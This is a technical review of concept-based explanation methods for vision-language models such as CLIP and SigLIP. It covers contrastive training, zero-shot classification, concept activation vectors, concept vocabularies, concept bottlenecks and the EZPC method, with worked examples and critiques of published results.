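# Concept-based explanations for vision-language models

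## Vision-language models and concept explanations: the background

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles both images and text. There are two main designs. A dual encoder turns an image into one vector and a text into another, then compares the two. People use dual encoders to search for and classify images, and as parts of larger systems. A generative vision-language model takes an image and a question or instruction, and writes a reply. Both designs turn the image into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that a person can't interpret by reading them. Concept-based explanation is the attempt to describe embeddings, and the predictions a model makes from them, using properties that people have words for, such as "striped", "wooden" or "crowded".

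### Learning from captions

Much of the research concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a dual encoder that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe its training in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first trained a model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly because the text that accompanies images varies so much. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its text.

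One training step takes $N$ image-text pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case). An image encoder computes a vector $x_i$ for each image, a separate text encoder computes a vector $y_i$ of the same size for each text, and the model scales all of them to length 1. It then compares every image with every text by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

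The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1 it reduces to the dot product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. The comparison gives an $N\times N$ table in which $N$ entries belong to true pairs and the other $N^2-N$ to mismatches. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the true entries and lower the rest, by minimising for each image

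$$-\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

together with a mirror-image term for each text. In effect every image poses a multiple-choice question with $N$ captions as the options. The temperature $\tau$ is a number that the model learns along the way, and it sets how much small differences in similarity count. Nothing in this objective mentions stripes or wood. If the embeddings encode such things, it is presumably because captions mention them often enough for the information to help in matching.

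Newer dual encoders differ from CLIP more in training than in design. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) replaces the multiple-choice question with a yes-or-no question about each image-text combination in the batch, and adds captioning and image-only tasks during training. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories, the paper lists 75.5% accuracy for a large version of the original CLIP and 85.0% for the largest SigLIP 2 model, both without using ImageNet's labelled training images. A concept method that requires only two encoders and a common space can in principle use either model.

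### Classifying with a list of words

That accuracy comes from zero-shot classification, "zero-shot" meaning that the user supplies no labelled examples. The user writes one short text, a prompt, for each category. The model embeds the prompts and the image, and the category whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image wins. Take a photograph of a zebra, three prompts and some invented similarities, with $\tau = 1/100$, so that the model multiplies each similarity by 100:

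| Prompt | Cosine similarity | After scaling | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a zebra | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| a photo of a horse | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| a photo of a tiger | 0.19 | 19 | 0.03% |

The last column comes from the softmax function, which raises $e$ to each scaled value and divides each result by the sum of all three. Without the scaling, the probabilities would be 34.6%, 33.5% and 31.9%, so the 95% comes from magnifying a small difference in angle. The 95% also depends on which animals are on the list. If the photograph showed an okapi, the model would still divide 100% among zebra, horse and tiger.

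The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the label alone, partly because single-word captions were rare in the training data.

Each prompt embedding from the text encoder serves as the weight vector of a linear classifier, and the score of a class is the dot product of that vector with the image embedding. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) therefore treats prompts as linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a model's vectors without changing the model. Most techniques for explaining embeddings with words depend on this equivalence between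 prompt embeddings and classifier weights.

### Models that write about images

Generative vision-language models usually contain the image half of a dual encoder. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, in which a bridge module connects a vision encoder such as CLIP's to a large language model. The encoder typically outputs a vector for each small patch of the image rather than one for the whole image. SigLIP 2, for example, produces 256 vectors for an image of 256 by 256 pixels divided into patches of 16 by 16. The bridge, which may be just a few neural-network layers, converts these vectors to the size the language model uses for tokens, its units of text. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence and generates its answer token by token.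 Image tokens resemble word tokens only in format, however, and *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports that matching them directly against the model's output vocabulary gives poor results.

### What a concept adds to a heatmap

The older way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by how strongly it influenced the output. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) criticises heatmaps for showing which part of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. On the zebra photograph, a heatmap might highlight the animal's flank, but stripes, high contrast, short hair and a horse-like outline all occupy those pixels, and the map can't show which of them mattered. A concept explanation names one of these features and gives it a number, such as how much "striped" raised the score for "zebra".

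Heatmaps can mislead even about location. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with a word written into each picture, sometimes the right word and sometimes a random one. They tested the networks on pictures without words to establish whether each one relied on the object or the word. Then 50 people studied saliency maps and rated how important the object and the word had been. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and people were about as confident when wrong as when right. Heatmaps should do well at this task because the object and the word were in different parts of the picture. The study was small and covered only two saliency methods, so it does not show that heatmaps fail in general, but it partly explains the interest in alternatives.

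### Concepts as directions

Kim and colleagues proposed the concept activation vector, and later work builds on the idea. To find the vector for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations (the internal numbers) at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space and points toward the striped side. In one of their tests, thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that a network's "dumbbell" class depended on arms.

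If $v$ is a vector of length 1 pointing towards "striped", the directional derivative $\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$ measures how fast the zebra score $h$ changes as the activations $f(x)$ of a picture move in that direction. The concept's score for the whole class is the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive.

Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so a vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and rejected a concept unless its score differed consistently from 0.5. A vector also reflects whatever the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

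All this presupposes that the network represents "striped" as a direction in the first place. That is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, gives as the claim that high-level concepts correspond to linear directions in activation space. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, state it more exactly. Take all pairs of inputs that differ in one concept only, say a clean kitchen and the same kitchen dirty, or a clean carpet and the same carpet dirty. The hypothesis holds for that concept if there is a single vector $v$ such that, for every pair,

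$$\phi(z')-\phi(z)=\alpha v$$

where $\phi$ gives the embedding and $\alpha$ is a number that may vary from pair to pair. A stricter version requires the same step length every time, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses. Even the looser version demands more than a successful linear classifier does. A flat boundary can separate clean from dirty although the individual changes from clean to dirty point in many different directions.

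Sonthalia and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 46 vision encoders. Since real photographs rarely come in pairs that differ only in the concept, they matched each picture with the most similar one that had the other value of the concept, then checked whether the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions. Within one kind of picture, the differences almost always aligned more than chance would explain. Across kinds, the results varied by concept. The direction for the change from two to three carried over from one kind of picture (handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots, spheres) to another in 46.9% of comparisons, compared with 18.3% for dry to wet and 81.7% for ancient to modern.

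CLIP-like models did better than classifiers trained on category labels, but not by enough to remove the concern. In the CLIP model for which the paper reports values, the change from two to three raised fingers had an average cosine of 0.74 with the direction learned from other pictures of fingers, but only 0.26 with the direction learned from handwritten digits.

A concept vector for "three" derived from drawn digits may miss much of what the model encodes about three fingers, so an analyst should test the vector on the kind of picture it is meant to explain.

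### A word in place of labelled pictures

Computing a concept activation vector requires a set of example images for each concept. In a dual encoder, the text encoder can produce a vector for "striped" from the word alone. Because images and texts share one embedding space, that vector can likewise serve as the weight vector of a linear classifier over image embeddings. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) obtains each concept vector by averaging the text embeddings of several captions. It also applies these vectors to vision models trained without text, after learning a linear map between such a model's embeddings and CLIP's.

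Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's zero-shot classifier matched, on average, a classifier trained on the same embeddings with four labelled images per class. The number of images per class needed to match zero-shot accuracy varied by dataset, from less than one to 184, with a median of 5.4. They explain that an image contains many things and its label does not show which of them matters, whereas a word specifies the concept directly. With the full training set, however, the trained classifier was 10 to 25 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on most datasets. CLIP was also weak at counting objects and classifying satellite images. These results are for class names such as "zebra" in a model from 2021, and they do not guarantee that a model can recognise attributes such as "striped" from their names.

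### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text embeddings share a common space but lie in entirely separate regions of it. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first described this modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They define it as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, a vector of length 0.82 in the CLIP model they measured. They attribute the gap to the random starting weights of the two encoders, which already place images and texts apart, and to a training objective that keeps them apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) recounts other causes proposed since, including mismatched pairs and captions that carry less information than their images.

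Zero-shot classification works despite the gap because it compares prompts only with one another, for the same image. Describing an image vector with text vectors is harder. If an analyst tries to rebuild the zebra photograph's embedding by adding up positive amounts of "striped", "horse" and "grass", the sum stays in the text region, so part of the error comes from the gap rather than from a missing concept. A word whose vector happens to lie closer to the image region may also score high for every picture. A common remedy is to subtract the average image embedding from the image embeddings and the average text embedding from the text embeddings. This removes the offset between the averages, but the two sets of vectors may still differ in other ways. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* also notes experiments in which narrowing the gap after training made a model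 perform worse.

### Choosing what to explain

Concept-based explanations can explain different things. One is a single prediction, such as why a model chose "zebra" and not "horse". *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) explains predictions by scoring the image and each class name on the same set of concepts, while a concept bottleneck is a classifier that must predict from concept scores alone. Another is an embedding, regardless of how it is later used, and the natural explanation is a short list of words. An explanation can also name what activates a component inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction found by a sparse autoencoder (a small network that learns to rebuild embeddings from a few directions at a time). Finally, it can describe which concepts images and texts share and which only one of them carries. An explanation that is right for one of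 these purposes can be wrong for another. For example, the embedding of a zebra photograph may well contain "grass" even though the model would still predict "zebra" without it.

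## Choosing the words that will serve as concepts

A concept explanation can only use words from its concept vocabulary. If "striped" is missing from the list, the explanation of a zebra photograph will use "black and white" or "horse-like" instead, and the reader has no way of noticing the omission. Unsuitable words are also hard to spot, because CLIP computes a similarity between an image and any text, including "endangered" and "delicious".

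### Sources of words

For some subjects, specialists have already compiled lists of descriptive terms. Birdwatchers describe species by leg colour, bill shape and head pattern, and these terms have agreed meanings that a person can check against a photograph. However, the wording may not suit a text encoder. In *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier study in which CLIP did not seem to recognise attributes defined by bird experts. They attribute this partly to phrases such as "crested head pattern", which people would rarely write in a caption.

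A language model can write a list for any set of classes at little cost. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which visual features help to distinguish each category in a photo. For a class $c$, the answers form a set of descriptors $D(c)$, such as "stripes" and "claws" for a tiger. The score of the class for an image $x$ is the average

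$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d\in D(c)}\phi(d,x)$$

where $\phi(d,x)$ is the CLIP similarity between the image and a text such as "tiger, which has stripes". The class with the highest average wins, and the separate similarities serve as the explanation. Menon and Vondrick kept the class name in each text because many descriptors are relative: a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". With a small CLIP model, ImageNet accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.0%. Users can also edit the descriptors. GPT-3 described weddings mostly by a groom in a tuxedo, and adding garments such as the kimono and the dashiki made the classifier better at recognising weddings from other cultures.

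GPT-3 wrote these descriptions without seeing any images. It listed the taste and smell of jackfruit, and it described ImageNet's "Vespa" class, which contains scooters, as a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian.

Caption words are a good choice because the text encoder learned from captions. They also do not depend on a list of classes, so they are suitable for describing any embedding. SpLiCE, which rewrites an embedding as a short weighted list of words, uses frequent caption words as its vocabulary. Encyclopedia articles are another source and are available for many classes, but *MADS* (2025) points out that they contain non-visual sentences.

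More recent work starts from the images. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows ten pictures of each class to a generative vision-language model and has a language model merge the ten descriptions into one. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead takes a large pool of existing words and keeps those that CLIP matches best to the images of each class. Its motivating example is the strawberry, which a language model will call red even though every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, is colourless.

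### Cleaning the list

The usual filters remove phrases that are too long, repeat another phrase, contain a class name or describe something that isn't visible. A long phrase may combine several properties, and one similarity score can't show which of them matched. Near-duplicates such as "furry" and "covered in fur" split the credit for one property between two entries, more or less arbitrarily. Gare and colleagues delete exact duplicates and any string that contains a class name. That rule would still leave "scooter" on the list for the class "Vespa", so somebody has to read the filtered list.

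A model may not be able to find a property that a person can see. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) compared heatmaps of CLIP's matching with the true position of the object that a word described. Colour words led to the right object most reliably, shape and material words did so to a limited degree, and location words such as "left" made no difference.

### When a phrase names the object

The class-name filter matters most, and Zang and colleagues explain why with the durian, a fruit covered in thorns. A photograph of a durian will score high on "spiky durian" whether or not CLIP has detected the spikes, because the word "durian" is enough for a match. Zang and colleagues call the class name a shortcut, and using "spiky" alone removes it. When they paired "California Gull" with randomly shuffled descriptions, CLIP still matched a picture of the gull to the prompts that contained its name.

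They measured the effect on nine datasets with a large CLIP model. Three of them show the pattern:

| Text in the prompt | ImageNet | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 71.6% | 63.1% | 91.8% |
| Class name and its descriptions | 75.0% | 63.5% | 92.4% |
| Class name and random descriptions | 70.1% | 62.1% | 91.6% |
| Descriptions only | 22.1% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Gare and colleagues found the same sharp drop in 2026 with a smaller CLIP model, from 59.5% to 15.5% on ImageNet. The last row is a harsh test, because "long tail" fits hundreds of animals and a handful of such phrases could not separate a thousand classes even if CLIP recognised each one perfectly. Still, a classifier whose accuracy depends this much on the class name gives little reason to believe that "stripes" determined its prediction.

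Zang and colleagues therefore look for properties that many objects share. They take three million captioned images, extract the objects from the captions by grammatical rules ("king penguin" from "a group of king penguins walking in the snow") and ask a language model for the visual features of each object. All the answers together form the candidate list. For each candidate $c$ they then compute two values per image: $x$, the CLIP similarity between image and candidate, and $y$, which is 1 if the language model considers the property relevant to the object in the caption and 0 otherwise. Candidates rank by the mutual information of the two, a measure of how much one value tells about the other:

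$$I(c)=\sum_{y}\sum_{x}P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Suppose the language model lists "white belly" for half of the images, and CLIP's similarity is high for 80% of that half and 20% of the other. The mutual information is then 0.28 bits. If "fish-eating" scores high for 50% of each half, its mutual information is 0 and it ranks at the bottom. But "white belly" would also get 0.28 bits if the two percentages were swapped. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gives high scores to negative relations as well as positive ones, so a high rank does not by itself show that the similarity rises when the property is present.

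For a particular task, they rerank the candidates using that task's images and add a bonus for properties that many classes share. An optional last step fine-tunes CLIP's final layers to improve the match between words and images. This step is unsuitable for explaining the original CLIP because it changes the model.

Crowd workers judged 100 sampled concepts per dataset, apparently for six of the nine datasets, with three votes per concept. They found 85.5% of the concepts visual and 92.3% free of class names, compared with 66.8% and 65.5% for LaBo, an earlier concept bottleneck whose concepts come from a language model. In a separate test on birds, workers looked at correctly classified images and judged whether the most heavily weighted concepts described them. With the new selection, 67.3% did, compared with 24.2% for concepts picked at random from a language model's list, which is a weak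 baseline. The test also doesn't show whether CLIP detected the concepts themselves, since most properties of gulls will fit a correctly classified picture of a gull even if CLIP recognised only the bird and not its white belly.

### Random words in place of descriptions

*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced the descriptors with random words and characters to test whether Menon and Vondrick's accuracy gains came from CLIP using the descriptors. A prompt might describe a waffle "which has jmhj, !J#m", for example. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% with plain prompts, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptors and 58.57% with random text. With a larger CLIP model, it was 69.14% with descriptors and 68.95% with random text. Roth and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from averaging many variants of a prompt, which makes the class embedding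 more robust. When they used a better baseline prompt than Menon and Vondrick's, "A photo of a …", the descriptors added only 1.1 points on ImageNet, compared with the 4.5 that Menon and Vondrick had reported.

Higher accuracy therefore does not show that CLIP recognised the properties, though the content of the text may still matter. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole descriptor lists between classes, average accuracy fell to 55.03%, lower than with no descriptors. Part of that loss may come from words in the lists that point to another class, and the swap made almost no difference on birds and pets. GPT-3's descriptors also changed more individual predictions than random text did, correcting some and making others wrong. Menon and Vondrick had one result without class names, from an experiment with only a few pictures. Descriptions alone retrieved pictures of Wordle, a game that became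 popular after CLIP was trained, while the name retrieved none.

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, reply that descriptions do help if they are well chosen. They use the class name in only one prompt, so that no gain can come from averaging variants of the name. Then, using some labelled images per class, they pick five descriptions for each class that distinguish it from the classes CLIP is most likely to confuse it with. Replacing GPT-3's own assignment of descriptions to classes with this selection raised accuracy from 43.3% to 49.9% on satellite images, from 63.0% to 66.4% on flowers and from 62.0% to 62.6% on ImageNet.

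In their controls, however, the same selection from a pool labelled only "random" reached 66.1% on flowers but 40.8% on satellite images. Meaning seems to have mattered for the satellite images, while the result on flowers probably came mostly from the labelled images. Ma and colleagues also report 50.1% on ImageNet with no weight on the class name, but the name had already narrowed the choice to three classes.

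Gare and colleagues avoid that problem by removing the class name. When they used images to choose five descriptors per class from the existing GPT-3 pool, ImageNet accuracy rose from 15.5% to 19.4%. A larger pool raised it to 23.8%. Guessing would give 0.1%, so descriptors alone carry information, though much less than names.

Another of their controls applies to any classifier trained on concept scores. They described each image by its similarity to 1,024 texts and trained a linear classifier on those similarities. Its accuracy was 71.1% when the texts were real attributes and 65.4% when they were random strings, compared with 73.1% for a classifier trained on the original embedding. Similarities to a thousand arbitrary texts evidently preserve most of what the embedding contains, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the words mean what they appear to mean. Learned dictionaries need a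 random control for the same reason. All of these figures come from one early CLIP model, and newer encoders might differ.

### Which descriptions score highest

Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write descriptions close to the images of a class, rather than starting from a given list. The reward was the average cosine similarity between description and images, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the language model's original output. The penalty encouraged meaningful text. They tested seven dual encoders on six datasets and analysed the 33 of 42 combinations in which the new descriptions classified images better than 80 generic prompts.

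Many of the winning descriptions contained no information about the object, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by its name. These texts accounted for nearly all or a considerable part of the improvement in 26 of the 33 combinations. Informative descriptions alone improved accuracy in 19 combinations, and in 15 of those, non-visual facts, such as where a bird lives, were dominant or contributed significantly. For SigLIP, the training turned a description of the Chihuahua breed into an owner's memories of a dog called Huey. Descriptions also transferred imperfectly between encoders. On flowers, CLIP reached 73.7% with descriptions optimised for CLIP and 69.8% with those optimised for ALIGN, a similar model from Google.

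So a description can improve classification without mentioning anything visible. This experiment can't settle whether the image embeddings represent features such as stripes and spikes. The descriptions generally included the class name, so the reward measured which words around a name move it closer to the images. Phrases from web pages may do that simply because they resemble training captions. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning is unstable. ChatGPT sorted the descriptions into visual and non-visual, and its labels matched the researchers' own judgement in 88% of a sample. All seven encoders date from 2023 or earlier.

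### What words cannot express

The word "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. Roth and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by adding a category to the prompt, as in "a photo of a breed: a boxer". This raised average accuracy on their eight datasets to 58.96%, slightly higher than with GPT-3's descriptors. Adding a category does not bring the shortcut back, because a category that all the classes share can't distinguish one class from another.

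Negation is harder to handle. A low score for "striped" may mean that the animal has no stripes, that its stripes are hidden, or that the encoder handles the word badly. Adding "without stripes" to the vocabulary may not help, because CLIP-like models tend to treat text as a bag of words, and a model that does so will place "without stripes" close to "with stripes". A positive word for the absence is safer where one exists. For example, "colorless" was among the attributes that rose most when Gare and colleagues compared ImageNet-Sketch with ordinary ImageNet.

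A non-visual property can score high because the model associates it with the object, as with habitats and birds. The explanation will then present the property as something the model saw in the image. Conversely, a model may rely on a visual pattern that no word describes, such as a particular texture of background blur. A vocabulary of English words will miss that pattern or attribute it to the nearest word. The two-point accuracy gap between real attributes and the full embedding on ImageNet gives a rough idea of how much the words miss, and the gap grew to 5.5 points on artistic renderings. A better list of attributes might close part of the gap, so patterns without names may not account for all of it.

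### Checking a vocabulary before use

1. Collect candidates from more than one source, including words chosen with the help of images like those the explanation will cover.
2. Delete class names, their synonyms, duplicates and phrases that combine several properties. Have people read a sample of a hundred or so and mark whatever a photograph can't show.
3. For each remaining word, compare its similarity scores on pictures with and without the property, and confirm that the score is higher when the property is present. Include objects that break the usual association. Gare and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on fruit fell from 81% to 51% when the fruit had unusual colours, and that it drifted towards "lemon" for a yellow eggplant, so lemons alone are a poor test of "yellow".
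4. Replace the words with random strings of similar length and number, and separately swap the word lists between classes. If accuracy hardly changes, do not cite it as evidence for the words.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every new model or kind of image, since a list that works for one encoder may fail with another.

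## Explaining a classification through concept scores

The first part of a concept bottleneck turns an image into a vector of concept scores, and the second part predicts a class from those scores alone. A person can therefore follow how each concept affected the choice of class.

### A worked example

The second part is usually a linear layer. With $k$ concepts and scores $c_1,\dots,c_k$, class $y$ receives the score

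$$s_y=b_y+\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_{y,j}\,c_j$$

where $w_{y,j}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for that class and $b_y$ is a constant. The product $w_{y,j}c_j$ is what the concept contributes. Take a zebra photographed in deep shade, with invented scores and weights and both constants at 0:

| Concept | Score | Weight for zebra | Weight for horse | Adds to zebra | Adds to horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 0.1 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
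| brown | 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| mane | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| grass | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | 1.0 | 2.0 |

After a softmax, the model predicts "horse" with a probability of 73%. No concept adds more to "horse" than "mane", but "mane" adds the same amount to "zebra", so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The low score for "striped" probably caused the error. If a user who can see the stripes sets that score to 1.0, its contributions change to 3.0 for "zebra" and −2.0 for "horse", and the totals become 3.7 and 0.2. The model then predicts "zebra" with a probability of 97%, without retraining.

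Such a correction is called an intervention. The user's correction makes "brown" implausible, but its score stays at 0.6. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, describes newer designs that adjust related concepts after an intervention. It also notes that the two-part structure helps with debugging, because a wrong prediction must come from either a wrong score or wrong weights.

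Explaining a classification through concept scores assumes that the scores contain everything in the image that matters for the class. If the concept list is incomplete, the classifier becomes less accurate, or the scores of other concepts also encode the missing information.

### Scores without concept labels

The first concept bottlenecks, from 2020, were trained on images that people had labeled for every concept. CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, has such labels for 112 attributes, but most datasets have none. In 2023, three methods used CLIP in place of human labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and their successors.

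The post-hoc bottleneck of Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou scores each concept by the similarity between its text and the image, and trains only the linear layer. LaBo, by Yang and colleagues, has the same structure, with a language model generating the concepts and a softmax constraining the weights. Both need to run CLIP on every new image. The label-free bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues uses CLIP only in training. A separate image network learns to predict CLIP's similarities on the training images, and a sparse linear layer (one with few non-zero weights) predicts the class from the network's outputs. VLG-CBM, a 2024 successor, replaces the similarities with yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around each part of an image that matches a given phrase.

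Concept lists grew longer once researchers no longer had to label concepts by hand. For the CUB bird dataset, the label-free bottleneck used 370 concepts, VLG-CBM used 723 and LaBo used at least 2,000. Even after filtering, the lists contained concepts that an image cannot show, such as "A Mohs hardness of 10" and "Loud, rasping voice".

The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the papers it covers deal only with images. Most use continuous scores and a linear layer, and recent ones increasingly use CLIP and language models to choose and detect the concepts. Very few address tasks other than classification.

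### EZPC: concept scores for CLIP's own predictions

The bottlenecks described so far train a linear layer for a fixed list of classes. They therefore replace CLIP's zero-shot classifier and do not explain it. EZPC, the method that *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, keeps the list of classes open. It learns one matrix $A$ with a column for each of $m$ concepts. The matrix converts both the image embedding $v_x$ and the embedding $t_k$ of a class name into concept scores:

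$$c_x=v_xA,\qquad c_k=t_kA$$

The score of the class is the dot product of these two vectors,

$$\langle c_x,c_k\rangle=\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_x^{(j)}\,c_k^{(j)}$$

and each term in the sum is one concept's contribution. "Striped" contributes a lot to "zebra" if the photograph and the class name both score high on it. Two negative scores also multiply to a positive contribution, so a large contribution does not always mean that the concept is present. To add a class, the user only has to supply its name.

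The columns of $A$ start out as $\Phi$, CLIP's text embeddings of the concept phrases. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{dm}\sum_{i,j}(A_{ij}-\Phi_{ij})^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}(c_iC^{\top})\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(v_iT^{\top})\right)$$

The first term, the matching loss, keeps each column close to its phrase ($d$ is the length of an embedding). The second term, the reconstruction loss, compares the class probabilities computed from concept scores with those computed from CLIP's embeddings for each of the $B$ images in a batch. The rows of $T$ are the embeddings of the class names, and $C=TA$ holds their concept scores. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. CLIP's encoders stay fixed, and training requires images and class names but no concept or class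 labels for the images.

Neither loss is enough by itself. With the original phrase embeddings as $A$, accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, was 1.3% on the 80 classes used for training and 0% on the other 20. Always guessing the same training class would do equally well. Reconstruction loss alone restored accuracy to CLIP's level, but the columns of $A$ no longer had to match their phrases.

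The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance. With $\lambda=1$, the top concepts for a picture of an indigo bunting, a blue songbird, were "a vibrant blue color" and "a blue body". With $\lambda=100$, accuracy was one point higher, but the top concept was "a whiptail lizard" and the fourth was "a radiator cap". A user who chose $\lambda$ by accuracy would get the worse explanations.

The main experiments used a small CLIP model and let the classifier choose among all classes of a dataset, including the 20% left out of training. The accuracies below are harmonic means of the accuracies on seen and unseen classes. The last column gives the share of images for which EZPC and CLIP chose the same class.

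| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images of objects) | 40.8% | 40.3% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 69.3% | 68.2% | 92.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 47.4% | 46.5% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 53.0% | 48.1% | 72.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2% | 35.2% | 79.9% |

EZPC lost about a point or less on every dataset except the full ImageNet, where it lost five. With a SigLIP model on ImageNet-100, the difference shrank to 0.2 points. EZPC took 5.9 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.8 for CLIP alone and 339 for SpLiCE, which solves a small optimisation problem for each image.

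For explaining CLIP, however, the last column matters more than accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the two classifiers are almost equally accurate but disagree on one picture in five. For those pictures, EZPC explains a prediction that CLIP did not make. Users can identify them by running both classifiers, and should discard the explanation when the predictions differ. Even when the predictions match, the classifiers may have arrived at them in different ways.

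The columns may also no longer mean the same thing as their original phrases. After training on ImageNet-100, the cosine similarity between a column and its original phrase averaged 0.65. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* takes this as a sign that the meaning survived, but two different phrases in the original list had a higher average similarity, 0.69, so the 0.65 figure doesn't establish that. The images offer better evidence. The pictures with the highest scores for "large wings" were of birds, and on photographs of indigo buntings the score for "a blue-gray body" peaked on the bird 96.7% of the time, though this second test covered only one species and one concept chosen by hand.

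Another test removed the ten largest contributions from the class score. This changed the predicted class for 16.9% of 5,000 pictures, compared with 1.4% after removing ten random concepts. The removal changed only EZPC's sum, so the test shows that large terms matter to that sum but does not establish the paper's conclusion that CLIP uses these concepts to make its decisions. The result also reveals a problem with short explanations, because the prediction for the other 83% of pictures did not depend on the ten concepts that EZPC would have displayed. An average of 490 concepts per image contributed more than 0.01.

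Some displayed concepts describe the class more than the image. For images of the sea, the list included "a hammock", which was not visible. Multiplying image scores by class scores causes this, because a strong association with the class name can make up for a weak match with the image.

### What the image and the class name have in common

*Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2024) presents a training-free method for finding concepts that CLIP associates with both the image and the predicted class. The method starts with 4,229 descriptions of ImageNet classes, which were written by a language model and contain no class names.

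On the image side, the method groups the encoder's patch vectors to find the main object and divide it into parts. It marks one part at a time, for example with a red circle, runs the marked image through CLIP and picks the description that matches best. Another step discourages different parts from receiving the same description. On the text side, the method collects the descriptions whose embeddings are closest to that of the predicted class's name. The descriptions found on both sides are the mutual concepts. For a picture that CLIP classified as a bluetick coonhound, a hunting dog, the mutual concepts mostly concerned the snout.

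Sammani and Deligiannis measure how much the two lists share by computing the mutual information between them. They then delete the image-side descriptions one by one, starting with the most important, and recompute the mutual information each time. Their measure of shared knowledge is the area under the resulting curve, which is large if the mutual information stays high as descriptions are deleted. The class "siamang", a kind of gibbon, started with more mutual information than "sock" but lost it faster, so its area was smaller (1.82 compared with 2.10). Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that CLIP saw common patterns and styles more often in training than rare apes.

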